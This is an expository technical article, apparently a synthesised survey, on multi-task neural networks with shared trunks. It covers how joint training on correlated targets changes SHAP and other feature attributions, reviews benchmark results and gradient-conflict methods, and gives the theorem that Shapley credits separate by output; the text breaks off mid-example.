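# Joint training on correlated targets and its effect on the explanation of each output

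## Joint training and what makes an explanation faithful

In multi-task learning, one model learns to predict several things at once. From a single blood sample, it might estimate a person's age, sex and metabolic risk. The alternative is to train a separate model for each target. The two approaches can predict about equally well but compute their predictions differently, which matters when explaining a given output. Attribution methods explain an output by assigning each input a number for its contribution. In a joint model, however, what the model learns for one target can also be used to predict the others. If the targets are correlated, an explanation of one output may therefore include inputs that relate mainly to another target.

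### A shared trunk with separate heads

The standard design dates from the 1990s. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) compares four small neural networks, each with one output, to a single network with the same inputs, whose four outputs share one hidden layer. Modern versions have a deeper shared part, the trunk, and a small head for each target. *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025) describes a typical case, in which a three-layer trunk turns data on people's movements into an internal summary, and four heads use that summary to predict age, gender, income and number of children.

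Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures prediction error. For two targets the joint loss is

L = λ₁ℓ₁(θ, φ₁) + λ₂ℓ₂(θ, φ₂)

Here θ denotes the trunk's parameters, φ₁ and φ₂ the heads' parameters, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ the errors on the two targets. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each error counts. *An Information-theoretic Multi-task Representation Learning Framework for Natural Language Understanding* (2025) gives the same sum for any number of tasks. Only the error on target 1 affects φ₁, but both errors affect θ, so each training step changes the trunk in a way that compromises between the targets. Two separate models would have separate trunks, θ₁ and θ₂, and the error on one target would not affect the other's parameters. The mobility study weights its four losses equally, which is common, but equal weights do not guarantee equal influence because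 a target with larger errors can affect the trunk more.

A head does not have to use everything in the trunk. Caruana pointed out that training can keep a head's connections to unhelpful hidden units small, and that some units can come to serve only one target. How much the targets actually share therefore depends partly on capacity, roughly the width of the trunk. In looser designs ("soft" sharing), each target keeps its own parameters and training ties them together. According to *Multi-Task Learning for Sparsely-Labeled Time Series* (2026), the shared trunk is still the most common arrangement. It takes less memory than soft sharing but may be more open to harmful interactions between tasks.

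The name "multi-task" covers two rather different kinds of data, which *Multi-target prediction* (Waegeman, Dembczyński and Hüllermeier, 2018) illustrates with drug design and school exams. In drug design, chemists can measure how strongly each protein binds to every molecule in a set, so every example has a value for every target. A researcher can then compute the correlation between two targets directly and compare the explanations of two outputs for the same protein. In a table of exam marks with one column per school, each student usually has only one mark, because a student usually attends one school. There is then no pair of marks to correlate, and most of a joint model's outputs for a student concern exams that the student will never sit.

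### Two ways to attribute an output to its inputs

SHAP, the most familiar attribution method in this literature, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the inputs and the payoff is the prediction. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction over a background set of examples, then reveals the inputs of the example being explained one by one and records how much each changes the expected prediction. The change depends on the order, because an input revealed late may add little to the information from earlier ones. SHAP therefore averages over all possible orders, or approximates that average when there are too many. The resulting values add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. For a joint model, practitioners usually repeat the whole calculation for each output.

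The other, simpler method changes one input, holds the rest fixed, and measures how far each output moves. In a linear model, the two methods can agree exactly. Setting an input to its mean changes the prediction by the input's weight times its distance from the mean, and one common version of SHAP gives the same number. The methods disagree when inputs can substitute for each other. Suppose an alarm sounds if either of two sensors trips, and both have tripped. Resetting one sensor leaves the alarm on, so changing one input at a time gives each sensor zero credit. SHAP, starting from a background in which neither has tripped, gives each sensor half the credit, because it averages over both orders of adding the sensors and the first one added sets off the alarm.

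SHAP also leaves open what to assume about the inputs not yet revealed. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two answers. The "interventional" version fills in the missing inputs without regard to their correlation with the known ones. The "observational" version fills in values that usually accompany the known ones. Using health survey data on 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit, while observational SHAP gave it some because it correlates with inputs the model uses. However, the interventional version tests the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still treats the choice as unresolved.

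Observational SHAP can mislead when it is used to explain joint models. If two targets have different drivers and those drivers correlate, it will assign some credit for each output to the other target's drivers, even when the model predicts each target only from its own drivers. The apparent leakage between targets would then come from the explanation method.

### Faithful to the model, faithful to the target

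An attribution is faithful to the model when it correctly describes what the trained model computes. It is faithful to the target when it identifies the inputs that cause the target. An attribution for an accurate model can be faithful to the model but not to the target, because a model can predict well using inputs that are only correlated with the target.

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated customers renewing a subscription, so they knew what truly affected renewal. They trained a model to predict renewal from eight facts about each customer, and SHAP showed that more bug reports raised the predicted chance of renewal. This accurately describes the model, but in the simulation reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering bugs makes it less likely. Customers who need the product use it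 more, so they encounter and report more bugs, and they are also more likely to renew. Because the model had no measure of need, bug reports served as a proxy for it. This matters a good deal to a manager looking for ways to keep customers, though not for forecasting revenue.

This kind of error can occur without a hidden cause. In the same simulation, advertising had no effect on renewal, yet the model gave it a positive one. Ad spending followed monthly usage and recent upgrades, both of which were also inputs to the model. The training method favours simple models, so it used ad spending as a single input that summarised several real drivers of renewal.

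How to check an explanation depends on whether it should be faithful to the model or to the target, and Chen and colleagues tested both. To test faithfulness to the model, they used loan applications. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another, and tracked the predicted risk of default. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. To test faithfulness to the target, they took real gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000. The observational ranking recovered more of those 40 genes. It spreads credit over correlated genes, which helped because the model, a sparse regression, tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group and drop the others, including some of the real causes.

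Being "true to the data", their phrase for the observational approach, is still a weaker property than being faithful to the target. It means following the correlations in the data, and some features correlate with the target without causing it.

Attributions also vary in sharpness, meaning how far they concentrate on few inputs and differ clearly from one output to another. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, compared SHAP values from joint and separate networks on biomedical data. For the output that predicted sex, they described the joint model's attributions as slightly smoother and the separate model's as having sharper contrasts for certain variables. Sharper attributions are not necessarily better, since in the leukaemia simulation the ranking that gave no credit to genes the model did not use found fewer of the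 true causes. Smoothness is also ambiguous, because it may come from averaging away noise or from blurring together two targets that have different drivers.

### Correlated targets need not share structure

Correlation is a poor guide to whether two targets depend on the same inputs, though it is often the reason people use joint training. For example, let a and b be independent inputs with equal variance, and let the targets be a + b and a − b. The cross terms cancel, so the covariance of the targets is Var(a) − Var(b), which is zero. The targets are therefore uncorrelated even though they depend on the same inputs.

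In *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors*, Caruana and de Sa trained networks to predict two targets, a + b and a − b, each passed through an S-shaped function. The networks received a and b as binary codes, which they had to decode to compute either target. The correlation between the targets in the training sets was typically below 0.01 in size. Learning both together still reduced the average test error on the a + b target from 0.0648 to 0.0631 over 50 trials, a small but statistically significant gain. Supplying the a − b target as an extra input instead made no real difference (0.0647). Joint training helped because both targets required the network to decode the same inputs.

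The correct explanations of the two outputs still differ. Suppose a and b each average zero, and both equal 1 on a given input. Ignoring the S-shaped function, they contribute +1 and +1 to a + b, but +1 and −1 to a − b. A trunk that decodes both numbers well can serve both heads and keep the explanations distinct, because each head applies its own signs.

The reverse case is probably more dangerous for explanations. *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (Mohamud and Brink, 2025) set up two yes-or-no targets, one depending only on an input x₁ and the other only on x₂, and varied the correlation between x₁ and x₂. The targets were therefore correlated only through their inputs. The study trained a small model on the first target alone, with a penalty on large weights. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the model gave x₂ no weight. As the correlation approached 1, the weights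 on the two inputs became equal, because dividing the weight between near-duplicate inputs reduces the penalty.

That example involved no joint training. A model trained on a single target can also rely on an input that drives another target, so finding such an input in a joint model's explanation does not show that joint training is the reason the model uses it. Showing that requires a comparison with a separate model trained on the same data.

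There is also no simple test for whether two targets are related in the way that matters. Caruana called the lack of an adequate definition of related tasks one of the field's main open problems, and doubted that any theory would ever reliably predict which tasks help each other.

### Why train jointly, and what might leak

The most obvious reason to train jointly is to save computation when all the outputs are needed. Biccari and colleagues took about 89 seconds to train one network to predict age, sex and a metabolic risk score, and 249 seconds to train three separate networks one after another. Peak memory was nearly the same. But if the extra targets are there only to help predict a main one, the joint network usually needs more computation than a network trained on the main target alone.

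Joint training can also help when labels are scarce. When two targets depend on a common feature and each has its own measurement noise, a joint model can learn that feature from both sets of labels and average out some of the noise. Extra targets can also provide information during training that will be missing when the model is used. In Caruana's work on pneumonia, most of the useful laboratory results existed only for patients already in hospital, so they could not be inputs to a decision about admission, but they could still be used as additional outputs during training.

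A joint model is also convenient because there is only one model to store and inspect. But Caruana advised against using one network for every prediction where that meant mediocre performance on all the tasks, and he generally preferred to optimise for one target at a time. He also set aside the intelligibility of the learned models to concentrate on accuracy.

The feature sharing that makes joint training useful can also make explanations less faithful. When two targets need a common feature, joint training makes it easier to tell which inputs are relevant to that feature, which may improve the explanations of both outputs. If the targets merely correlate, training may instead build features from the first target's drivers, and the second head may rely on them. This sometimes causes negative transfer, meaning worse predictions than a separate model would make. But as long as the correlation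 holds, the second head can predict well from the first target's drivers, and an accuracy check will not reveal that it relies on them.

Mohamud and Brink give a partial example of such borrowing, although they reused a finished trunk instead of training jointly. They placed two digits side by side in one image and trained a convolutional network to name the left digit. They then froze everything but the output layer and retrained that layer to name the right digit. They measured which pixels mattered with integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up an output's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a black image to the real one. Even when the two labels were uncorrelated, the retrained network relied heavily on the left half of the image, which held no information about the right digit. The attributions to the left half evidently described something the network really did,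 so a more accurate attribution method would not have removed them. Joint training should do better, because errors on the right digit would also reshape the trunk. Retraining more layers did raise accuracy on the right digit.

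## Benchmarks of when joint training improves predictions

An attribution describes the function that a model has learned, so joint training affects explanations by changing that function. Most benchmarks measure only how this change affects the error on new examples. Joint training greatly improves predictions for some targets and worsens them for others (negative transfer), often within the same model. The result for a given pair of targets can also reverse when the network or the dataset changes, which makes general rules hard to find.

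### Early gains and where they came from

Caruana began with a simulated driving problem. The input was a strip of 32 pixels from an image of a road, and the main target was the steering direction. The joint network also predicted eight other properties of the scene, such as the position of the road's edges and the brightness of its surface. Its steering error was 0.058, compared with 0.069 for the best network trained on steering alone. On a robot's photographs of doors, joint training cut the error in locating the doorknob by 23.5% and the error in telling single from double doors by 31.4%.

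The gains were uneven. In the driving problem, joint training did not improve predictions of the centre line's brightness. In the pneumonia data, which covered 14,199 patients, there were 6% to 12% fewer deaths among the patients ranked as low risk when laboratory results were added as extra outputs. The difference was statistically significant only when the low-risk group included at least 30% of patients.

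In Caruana's experiments, the benefit of joint training evidently came from information in the extra targets rather than from side effects such as adding noise to training or using up spare capacity. When he shuffled the values of the extra targets among the training examples, which kept their distribution but broke their connection to the main target, the gains disappeared. He also tried separate networks of many sizes, and found that joint networks larger than all the separate ones combined still did better.

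He also examined how much the outputs of one network shared its 64 hidden units. The network learned 120 functions of six variables, each of the form "if A is above ½, output B, otherwise output C". Outputs with more variables in common tended to depend on the same hidden units, while outputs with none in common tended to use different ones. This is encouraging for explanations because a shared hidden layer need not blend unrelated targets. But the experiment did not examine correlated variables, where the variables that drive one target can serve as proxies for those that drive another.

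### The same pair of targets can help or hurt

In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) ran a much more systematic test on about four million images of building interiors. Each image had five targets: the type of object at each pixel (segmentation), depth, the direction each surface faces (surface normals), distinctive points (keypoints) and edges. They trained a network on each of the 31 possible combinations of targets, then repeated this with a larger network and with less data.

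Whether joint training improved predictions depended partly on whether the comparison fixed the size of each model or the total computation. With the smaller network design, one model for all five targets had a total loss 19% worse than five separate models, each the same size as the joint one. When the separate models were shrunk so that the total computation matched, the joint model did 0.3% better, and models for three or four targets did 4% to 5% better.

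The table shows some of the results for pairs of targets. Each figure is the change in performance on the first target when a network also learned the second, relative to a network that learned only the first with half the computation.

| Target | Learned with | Small network | Large network | Large network, 5% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | Segmentation | −34.6% | +27.8% | −21.9% |
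| Segmentation | Depth | +4.2% | +1.7% | −12.6% |
| Depth | Surface normals | +2.5% | +7.1% | +15.4% |
| Surface normals | Keypoints | 0.0% | −10.1% | −2.3% |
| Keypoints | Surface normals | +1.4% | +89.0% | −1.4% |

Across all pairs, the results for the small network barely correlated with those for the large one (0.08). The average effect rose from −1.2% to +13.5% with the larger network, but the number of pairings that helped a target rose only from 11 to 12 out of 20. A few very large gains on edges and keypoints account for most of the rise in the average. Those gains may partly reflect weak baselines, because the study did not tune its training settings.

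Joint training also affected the two targets in a pair differently. Learning surface normals helped the other target in 15 of 16 models, but predictions of surface normals usually got worse. Similarity between targets did not reliably predict whether they would help each other. Depth and surface normals both describe three-dimensional shape, but in the small network they slightly hurt each other on average. In a second set of tasks, however, four closely related 3D targets mostly helped one another.

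### Capacity and alignment

*Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) explains theoretically why the size of the shared trunk matters. In a linear joint model for k targets, the trunk computes r weighted sums of the inputs. If r is at least k, the trunk can hold a separate sum for each target, so the joint model can fit the training data exactly as the separate models would, with no transfer between targets. If r is smaller than k, the targets have to share sums, which can help or hurt. The paper concludes that the trunk should be narrower than the separate models' combined width.

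Their experiment on six text-classification tasks seems to support this. The best shared width was 100, while the best widths for the separate models added up to 1,205. Average accuracy rose from 82.6% to 85.1%, but accuracy at classifying question types fell from 85.7% to 78.7%. The largest gains came on two sets of film reviews, but both sets draw on the same collection, so joint training may have exposed the model to some test sentences. On the other four tasks, average accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

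In Caruana's experience, by contrast, joint performance often dropped when the shared layer was much smaller than the separate layers combined, and more targets usually needed a wider shared layer. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns models that fit the training data as closely as possible. Caruana stopped training early, so even a wide shared layer could retain features that several targets had shaped.

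Wu and colleagues also showed that two targets can follow nearly the same rule and still interfere. In their simulation, two linear targets had almost identical weights, but their inputs varied in different directions. Joint training made predictions of one target worse until the other had many more examples. This problem can arise only when the targets have different examples, as with exam marks from different schools, because targets measured on the same examples share the same inputs.

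### Choosing groups of targets

Trying every combination of targets quickly becomes impractical. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed training all the targets together once and measuring their effects on each other along the way. At a given step, the method updates the trunk using only target i's error and checks what happens to target j's error on the same examples. The affinity of i for j is

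Z(i→j) = 1 − Lⱼ(after) / Lⱼ(before)

If the update reduces target j's loss from 0.50 to 0.49, the affinity is 0.02. A negative value means the update increased j's loss. The method averages these values over training, chooses the groups with the highest total affinity and trains a new network for each group.

On images of interiors, the chosen groups had a total test loss 10.0% lower than that of one network for all five targets, but only 1.5% lower than that of five separate networks. Training the targets separately therefore gave most of the improvement over full sharing. On nine attributes of faces, the method chose a partner at least as good as a random one for eight attributes, but chose the worst available partner for the ninth.

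The best groups also depended on training details. Fifty and colleagues trained all 511 combinations of the nine attributes under three settings. Groups that were best with half the batch size (the number of examples per update) or twice the learning rate (the size of each update) were 0.25% to 3.21% less accurate than the best groups under the original setting. A high affinity means that an update for one target reduces another's error, which can happen whether or not both targets depend on the same inputs. Fifty and colleagues warned readers not to interpret affinity as similarity between tasks.

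*Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity* (2024) presents an estimator that, in one comparison, needed about a fiftieth of the computation of Fifty and colleagues' method. Recent work has also questioned whether effects measured separately can be combined. Fifty and colleagues score a group of three or more targets by averaging the affinities of its pairs, and Standley and colleagues found that a similar shortcut chose groups nearly as good as those from a full search. But two targets might each help a third and still hurt it together, for example by using up the trunk's capacity.

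Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) tested for such interactions in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*. They predicted how a model would perform after training on any subset of its tasks, using either a sum of separate effects or a more flexible function. The flexible function's estimates of each task's influence had a 25% higher correlation with the effect of removing the task and retraining. In modular arithmetic, its prediction error was 1.5, compared with 4.6 for the sum. These results suggest checking a group of tasks as a whole, but they do not overturn the earlier vision results, because the experiments ranged from arithmetic to robot control and did not focus on correlated targets.

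A model can also learn which features to share. In *InterroGate* (Ehteshami Bejnordi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), for every feature at each layer, each target has a switch that selects either a shared or a private version. Training sets the switches, which then stay fixed. The settings show where each target uses private features, although earlier layers can still pass information from other targets into those features.

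### When gradients conflict

Negative transfer is usually attributed to targets requiring different changes to the trunk. A target's gradient gives the rate at which its loss would rise as each trunk parameter increased, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If a small step subtracts ηd from the parameters, where η is the learning rate and d is the direction, the loss of target i falls by about η(gᵢ · d). Here gᵢ is the target's gradient, and the dot product gᵢ · d is the sum of the products of matching entries. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, because a small step directly against one gradient then increases the other target's loss.

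Suppose the trunk has two parameters and the gradients are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.5, 1). Their dot product is −0.5, so a step for target 1 alone would raise target 2's loss by 0.5η. Ordinary joint training adds the gradients to get (0.5, 1). Both losses still fall, by 0.5η and 0.75η, but by less than the η and 1.25η that each target's own gradient would have achieved.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced a remedy called PCGrad. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each one the part that points against the other:

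g₁′ = (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4)

g₂′ = (−0.5, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

The multipliers are 0.5 divided by the squared length of the other gradient (1.25 for g₂ and 1 for g₁). Each new gradient is at right angles to the other target's original gradient, so to a first approximation it no longer raises that target's loss. The new gradients add up to (0.8, 1.4), and the losses fall by 0.8η and 1.0η.

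That looks like an improvement for both targets, but the new step is also 44% longer. It equals (0.8, 1.4) = 1.5g₁ + 1.4g₂, so ordinary training with loss weights of 1.5 and 1.4 would take exactly the same step. With two conflicting targets, PCGrad always amounts to reweighting the losses, with weights that change during training. It could still help where the gradients vary a lot during training, and the 2020 paper argues that it helps most when one gradient is much larger and the loss curves sharply. But a fair comparison has to tune the learning rate and the fixed weights too. Kurin and colleagues and Xin and colleagues argued in separate 2022 papers that well-tuned fixed weights do as well as these more elaborate methods.

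### How the scale of a loss matters

Conflicting gradients do more harm when one is much larger than the other. In the same example, suppose the units of target 1 change so that its values are ten times larger. Once the predictions are in the new units, its squared error is 100 times larger and its gradient is (100, 0). The gradients now sum to (99.5, 1), and a step based on this sum raises target 2's loss by 48.75η, whereas before the change the conflict only slowed the decrease in that loss.

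*Rethinking Resource Competition in Multi-Task Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues) measures this imbalance with the ratio 2ab / (a² + b²), where a and b are the lengths of the two gradients. The ratio is 1 when the lengths are equal and approaches 0 as one target dominates. In the example it drops from 0.99 to 0.02. Putting all targets on the same scale fixes a mismatch in units, but not imbalances that arise because some targets are noisier or use a different kind of loss.

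Targets also train at different speeds. Caruana found that joint training usually worked better when all the targets reached their best performance at about the same time. If an extra target finishes early, it can begin to overfit and cause the main target to overfit too. He recommended lowering the learning rate for the fastest targets and saving a snapshot of the network when each target is at its best. With snapshots, the explanations of two outputs may describe different versions of the trunk.

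Noise is another reason to weight targets unequally. Wu and colleagues considered two targets with the same underlying rule, one measured exactly and the other with error, and showed that giving the exact target more weight brings the trunk closer to the true rule. On 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 diseases, a weighting method based on this idea improved the average score by only 0.4% over equal weights. The gain was larger (1.0%) in tests on pairs of diseases where they had replaced 20% of one disease's labels with random ones.

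Mao and colleagues compared equal weighting of all the losses with 15 methods for balancing or adjusting gradients. On street scenes, using the smaller of two networks, only one method beat equal weights on all three targets, and PCGrad did worse on all three. On images for robotic grasping, three methods beat equal weights on all six measures. These runs covered only the early part of training, so they don't show which method would do best by the end. Fifty and colleagues, who trained for longer, found that on the face attributes, choosing better groups of targets to train together helped more than PCGrad or two loss-balancing methods did.

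The amount of gradient conflict did not strongly predict performance either. Mao and colleagues ranked the methods by conflict and by accuracy, then counted how often the two rankings put a pair of methods in the same order. Agreement of 50% would mean no relationship. Agreement ranged from 51% to 64% on the grasping images, but reached 84% for depth in one test on street scenes, so conflict is sometimes informative.

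One proposed alternative to gradient conflict measures whether one head or many depend on each shared feature in the trunk's output. It tracked performance better than gradient conflict did for predicting the outlines of objects, but not for predicting the boxes around them. It is closer to an explanation than gradient conflict is, because it describes how the model computes its outputs. But it traces outputs back only to shared features, and a feature that only one head uses can still combine inputs that drive several targets.

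### Comparing targets by their input-effect curves

*An Explainable Multi-Task Similarity Measure* (Hidalgo and Rodriguez, 2026) compares targets by how a model's predictions respond to each input. It uses accumulated local effects, which produce one curve per input. The method divides an input's range into intervals. For the examples in each interval, it moves the input from the lower edge to the upper edge, holds the other inputs fixed and averages the change in the prediction. Adding up these averages across the range gives the curve. Because each example moves only a short distance, the method mostly avoids the unrealistic combinations of inputs that interventional SHAP can create.

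To compare two curves, the measure pairs their points in order and adds up the distances between them. It gives more weight to places where the two targets have different amounts of data. The overall distance from target t to target u is

δ(t, u) = Σⱼ wⱼ minₖ D(fⱼ, hₖ)

Here fⱼ is the curve of input j for target t, hₖ is the curve of input k for target u, D is the distance between them, and wⱼ is the importance of input j for target t. Lower values mean greater similarity. Taking the minimum matches inputs that have different names or positions in the two datasets. When both datasets have the same inputs, it is simpler to compare each input's curves for the two targets.

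In a simulation with five targets and five inputs, the first two targets had similar curves for every input, and the distance between the two targets was 7.3. The first and fourth targets differed mainly in their response to one input. Their curves for that input were 133 apart and the input's importance was 0.27, so it contributed about 36 of the total distance of 42. The measure's main advantage over affinity is that it identifies which inputs make two targets different.

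Hidalgo and Rodriguez also applied the measure to a joint model of face attributes. The model first predicted 20 attributes, such as baldness and heavy makeup, and then used them to predict 20 others. The distance was 0.17 between "male" and "moustache" and 0.88 between "moustache" and "wearing lipstick". These results are plausible, but they describe the model, and a joint model might produce similar curves either because the same inputs drive both attributes or because both heads use the same features to predict correlated labels. Comparing the curves with those from separate models would help distinguish these cases.

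The measure can also miss interactions. If the effect of one input depends on another, their individual curves may both be flat even when the two together matter a great deal. The measure was not primarily a tool for choosing which targets to train together. For the earlier pair of targets a + b and a − b, the curves for b slope in opposite directions, so the targets would score as different. Yet joint training helped in Caruana and de Sa's experiment with such a pair.

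### What predicts a gain, and why it may not improve explanations

The benchmarks only partly support the expectation, common among researchers, that joint training helps most when data are scarce. When Standley and colleagues cut their data to 5%, about 200,000 images, 12 of the 20 pairings made predictions worse. However, they cut the data for every target, so no target had plentiful labels that could help with another. Wu and colleagues' theory concerns a more favourable case, in which a target with few examples is trained alongside a closely related one with many. The difficulty of the target may also matter. In Caruana's work on predicting what a robot would sense as it moved, joint training reduced error by 10.9% at eight metres but made no significant difference at one metre.

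A gain is also more likely when the targets need the same inputs, though theory for linear models requires the overlap to exceed a threshold. The trunk needs enough capacity for what the targets do not share, and no single loss should dominate training. These conditions are reasons to try joint training, but they do not guarantee a gain. Standley and colleagues' results changed sign easily, so a comparison with well-tuned separate models is still necessary.

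Little can be inferred about explanations from a gain in accuracy, even a real one. Caruana ran an experiment in which a network could learn each of two targets in two ways. Solution A worked for both targets, B only for the first and C only for the second. Networks trained on one target were equally likely to learn either of its solutions, but networks trained on both usually learned A for both. He then changed the first target so that training on it always led to B. The joint networks now usually learned C for the second target, although A would still have worked for it, so the first target had influenced which solution they learned for the second. If two such solutions rely on different inputs, their explanations will differ even when their accuracy is the same.

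Joint training can make predictions of a target more accurate while making their explanation less faithful to that target. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Target 1 equals x₁ and target 2 equals x₂. A separate model for target 1, with a strong penalty on its weights, might predict 0.5x₁, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. If a joint model has room for only one feature in its trunk and target 2 dominates the loss, the trunk learns x₂. The first head's best prediction is then 0.9x₂, with an error of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the joint model is more accurate. But interventional SHAP would correctly attribute its prediction of target 1 entirely to x₂, which has no effect on that target.

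## Theorems on attributing several outputs to the same inputs

Biccari and colleagues proved that no attribution rule that considers all the outputs together can keep the axioms behind the Shapley value. Such a rule might have avoided giving one target's drivers credit for another target. The theorem settles how to divide the credit for a given model's outputs, but the model may still have learned the wrong function for one of them.

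### The Shapley formula and its four axioms

SHAP needs a number v(S) for every set S of inputs. This is the model's expected prediction given only the inputs in S, minus its average prediction. Game theorists call v a game. With n inputs, the credit for input i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is the change in v when input i is added to S. With two inputs, the formula reduces to φ₁ = ½v({1}) + ½(v({1,2}) − v({2})).

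Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to v for the full set of inputs, which is the difference between this prediction and the average one.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every set get the same credit.
- Dummy: an input that adds nothing to any set gets no credit.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, its credits are the sums of theirs. Biccari and colleagues also require credits to scale with the game, so that doubling v doubles them.

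### Why the outputs separate

With several outputs, v(S) becomes a list of numbers, one per output, and so does each input's credit. Biccari and colleagues applied the same four axioms to these lists. This weakens the dummy axiom, because an input is now a dummy only if it affects none of the outputs. An input that affects predictions of age but not of sex is not a dummy, so this axiom alone would allow a rule to give it credit for the prediction of sex.

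The four axioms together rule this out. The proof uses unanimity games, which equal 1 if a set of inputs contains every member of some group T and 0 otherwise. Suppose output k is such a game and every other output is always zero. Inputs outside T are dummies and get no credit. Inputs in T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they all get the same list of credits, one for each output. By efficiency, these lists must add up to 1 on output k and 0 on every other output. Each input in T therefore gets 1/|T| on output k and zero on the others.

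Any game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so additivity extends the result to all games. For example, the alarm sounds if either of two sensors trips, so its game is the unanimity game for sensor 1, plus the one for sensor 2, minus the one for both together. Each sensor gets 1 − ½ = ½, which matches the earlier SHAP result. With several outputs, the same steps apply to each one, and no credit is transferred between outputs. Running SHAP once per output, the usual practice, is therefore the only method that satisfies these axioms.

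### What a rule that mixes outputs must give up

A rule that mixes outputs must break at least one axiom, but which one depends on the rule. A rule that moves a tenth of each input's credit for output 1 to output 2 breaks efficiency, because the credits for output 1 add up to only 90% of the required total. A rule that divides each output's total in proportion to the inputs' overall importance across all outputs keeps efficiency but breaks additivity, and it also gives credit for output 2 to an input that affects only output 1.

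A rule could instead drop the dummy axiom. For example, it could take each input's credit for output 1, add its credit for output 2, and subtract the average credit for output 2 across the inputs. These adjustments sum to zero, so the rule still satisfies efficiency, but it can give credit to an input that affects nothing. None of these rules looks like a better explanation of a joint model. Biccari and colleagues suggest relaxing efficiency or additivity, or introducing preferences among the outputs, but do not develop an alternative.

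The case for treating outputs together is stronger when they are shares of a whole, such as the probabilities of three classes. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, replaced ordinary addition with an operation that multiplies the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. They proved that only one rule satisfies linearity, symmetry and efficiency under this operation. This rule amounts to computing ordinary Shapley values for log-ratios such as log(p₁/p₂), so it is compatible with the separation theorem. However, the credits no longer add up in units of probability, and the method does not suit targets that are not parts of a whole, such as age and metabolic risk.

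The attributions in *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) give the probability that an input switches the predicted class, for example from cat to dog. Suppose an output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is present. Starting from neither, whichever input is added first raises the output by 1, and the other then lowers it by 1. Each input's ordinary Shapley value averages over both orders and is therefore zero, although adding either input always changes the output. The distributional value records both changes, and its average is the ordinary Shapley value.

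### How far attributions can move when predictions differ

A joint model and a separate model rarely make identical predictions, so it would be useful to know how much their attributions can differ. For two models f and g of the same output, Biccari and colleagues proved that

|φᵢ(f) − φᵢ(g)| ≤ 2 max |f − g|

where the maximum is over inputs that occur in the data. The proof is short. A Shapley value is an average of terms of the form v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and each term is the difference between two expected predictions. Switching from f to g changes each expected prediction by at most max |f − g|.

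The factor of two is close to the best possible. Suppose g predicts an age one year higher than f for the 1% of people with a certain mutation, and one year lower for everyone else. If the mutation is unrelated to the other inputs, the mutation's attribution for a carrier differs by 1.98 years between the models. In other cases the bound is far too loose. If g is five years higher than f for everyone, the bound allows a change of ten years, but the attributions are identical because the models' averages also differ by five years.

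Biccari and colleagues' bound is much too loose to explain why the joint and separate networks had similar attributions in the biomedical experiment, although they cite it for that purpose. The networks' root-mean-square errors when predicting age were 8.31 and 7.94 years, respectively. The paper does not report how far apart their predictions were, but the errors imply a root-mean-square gap of at least 0.36 years, and the largest gap for any one person was probably several years. If it was five, the bound would let the attribution of every input change by ten years. The reported figures also imply that ages in the test set had a standard deviation of about 13.5 years, so a typical prediction was perhaps ten years from the average. The attributions of all the inputs together have to add up to that difference.

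Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) gave an older but more informative result in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*. The mean squared difference between two models' attributions to each input, summed over all inputs, is at most the mean squared difference between the models' predictions. If two models' predictions of age had a root-mean-square difference of two years and there were 50 inputs, the root-mean-square difference per attribution would be at most 2/√50, or about 0.28 years. The attributions to a few inputs could still differ by more.

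Both bounds assume observational SHAP, which most later papers call conditional SHAP. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), the software used in the biomedical experiment gives a biased approximation of interventional SHAP. Neither bound therefore applies directly to that experiment's results.

### An exact attribution of the wrong function

By the separation theorem, the explanation of output 1 depends only on the function the model computes for output 1. But training on target 2 may have changed that function, as a small linear model illustrates.

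Let x₁ and x₂ be independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the targets be 2x₁ and x₁ + 3x₂. A joint model has a trunk of width one, so it can pass only one number, h = ux₁ + wx₂, to its two heads. Each head multiplies h by its own weight. Training minimises the unweighted sum of the two squared errors.

We can fix the scale of h by setting u² + w² = 1, which gives h a variance of 1. The best weight for each head is then the covariance of its target with h, which is 2u for the first and u + 3w for the second. Together the heads explain a variance of

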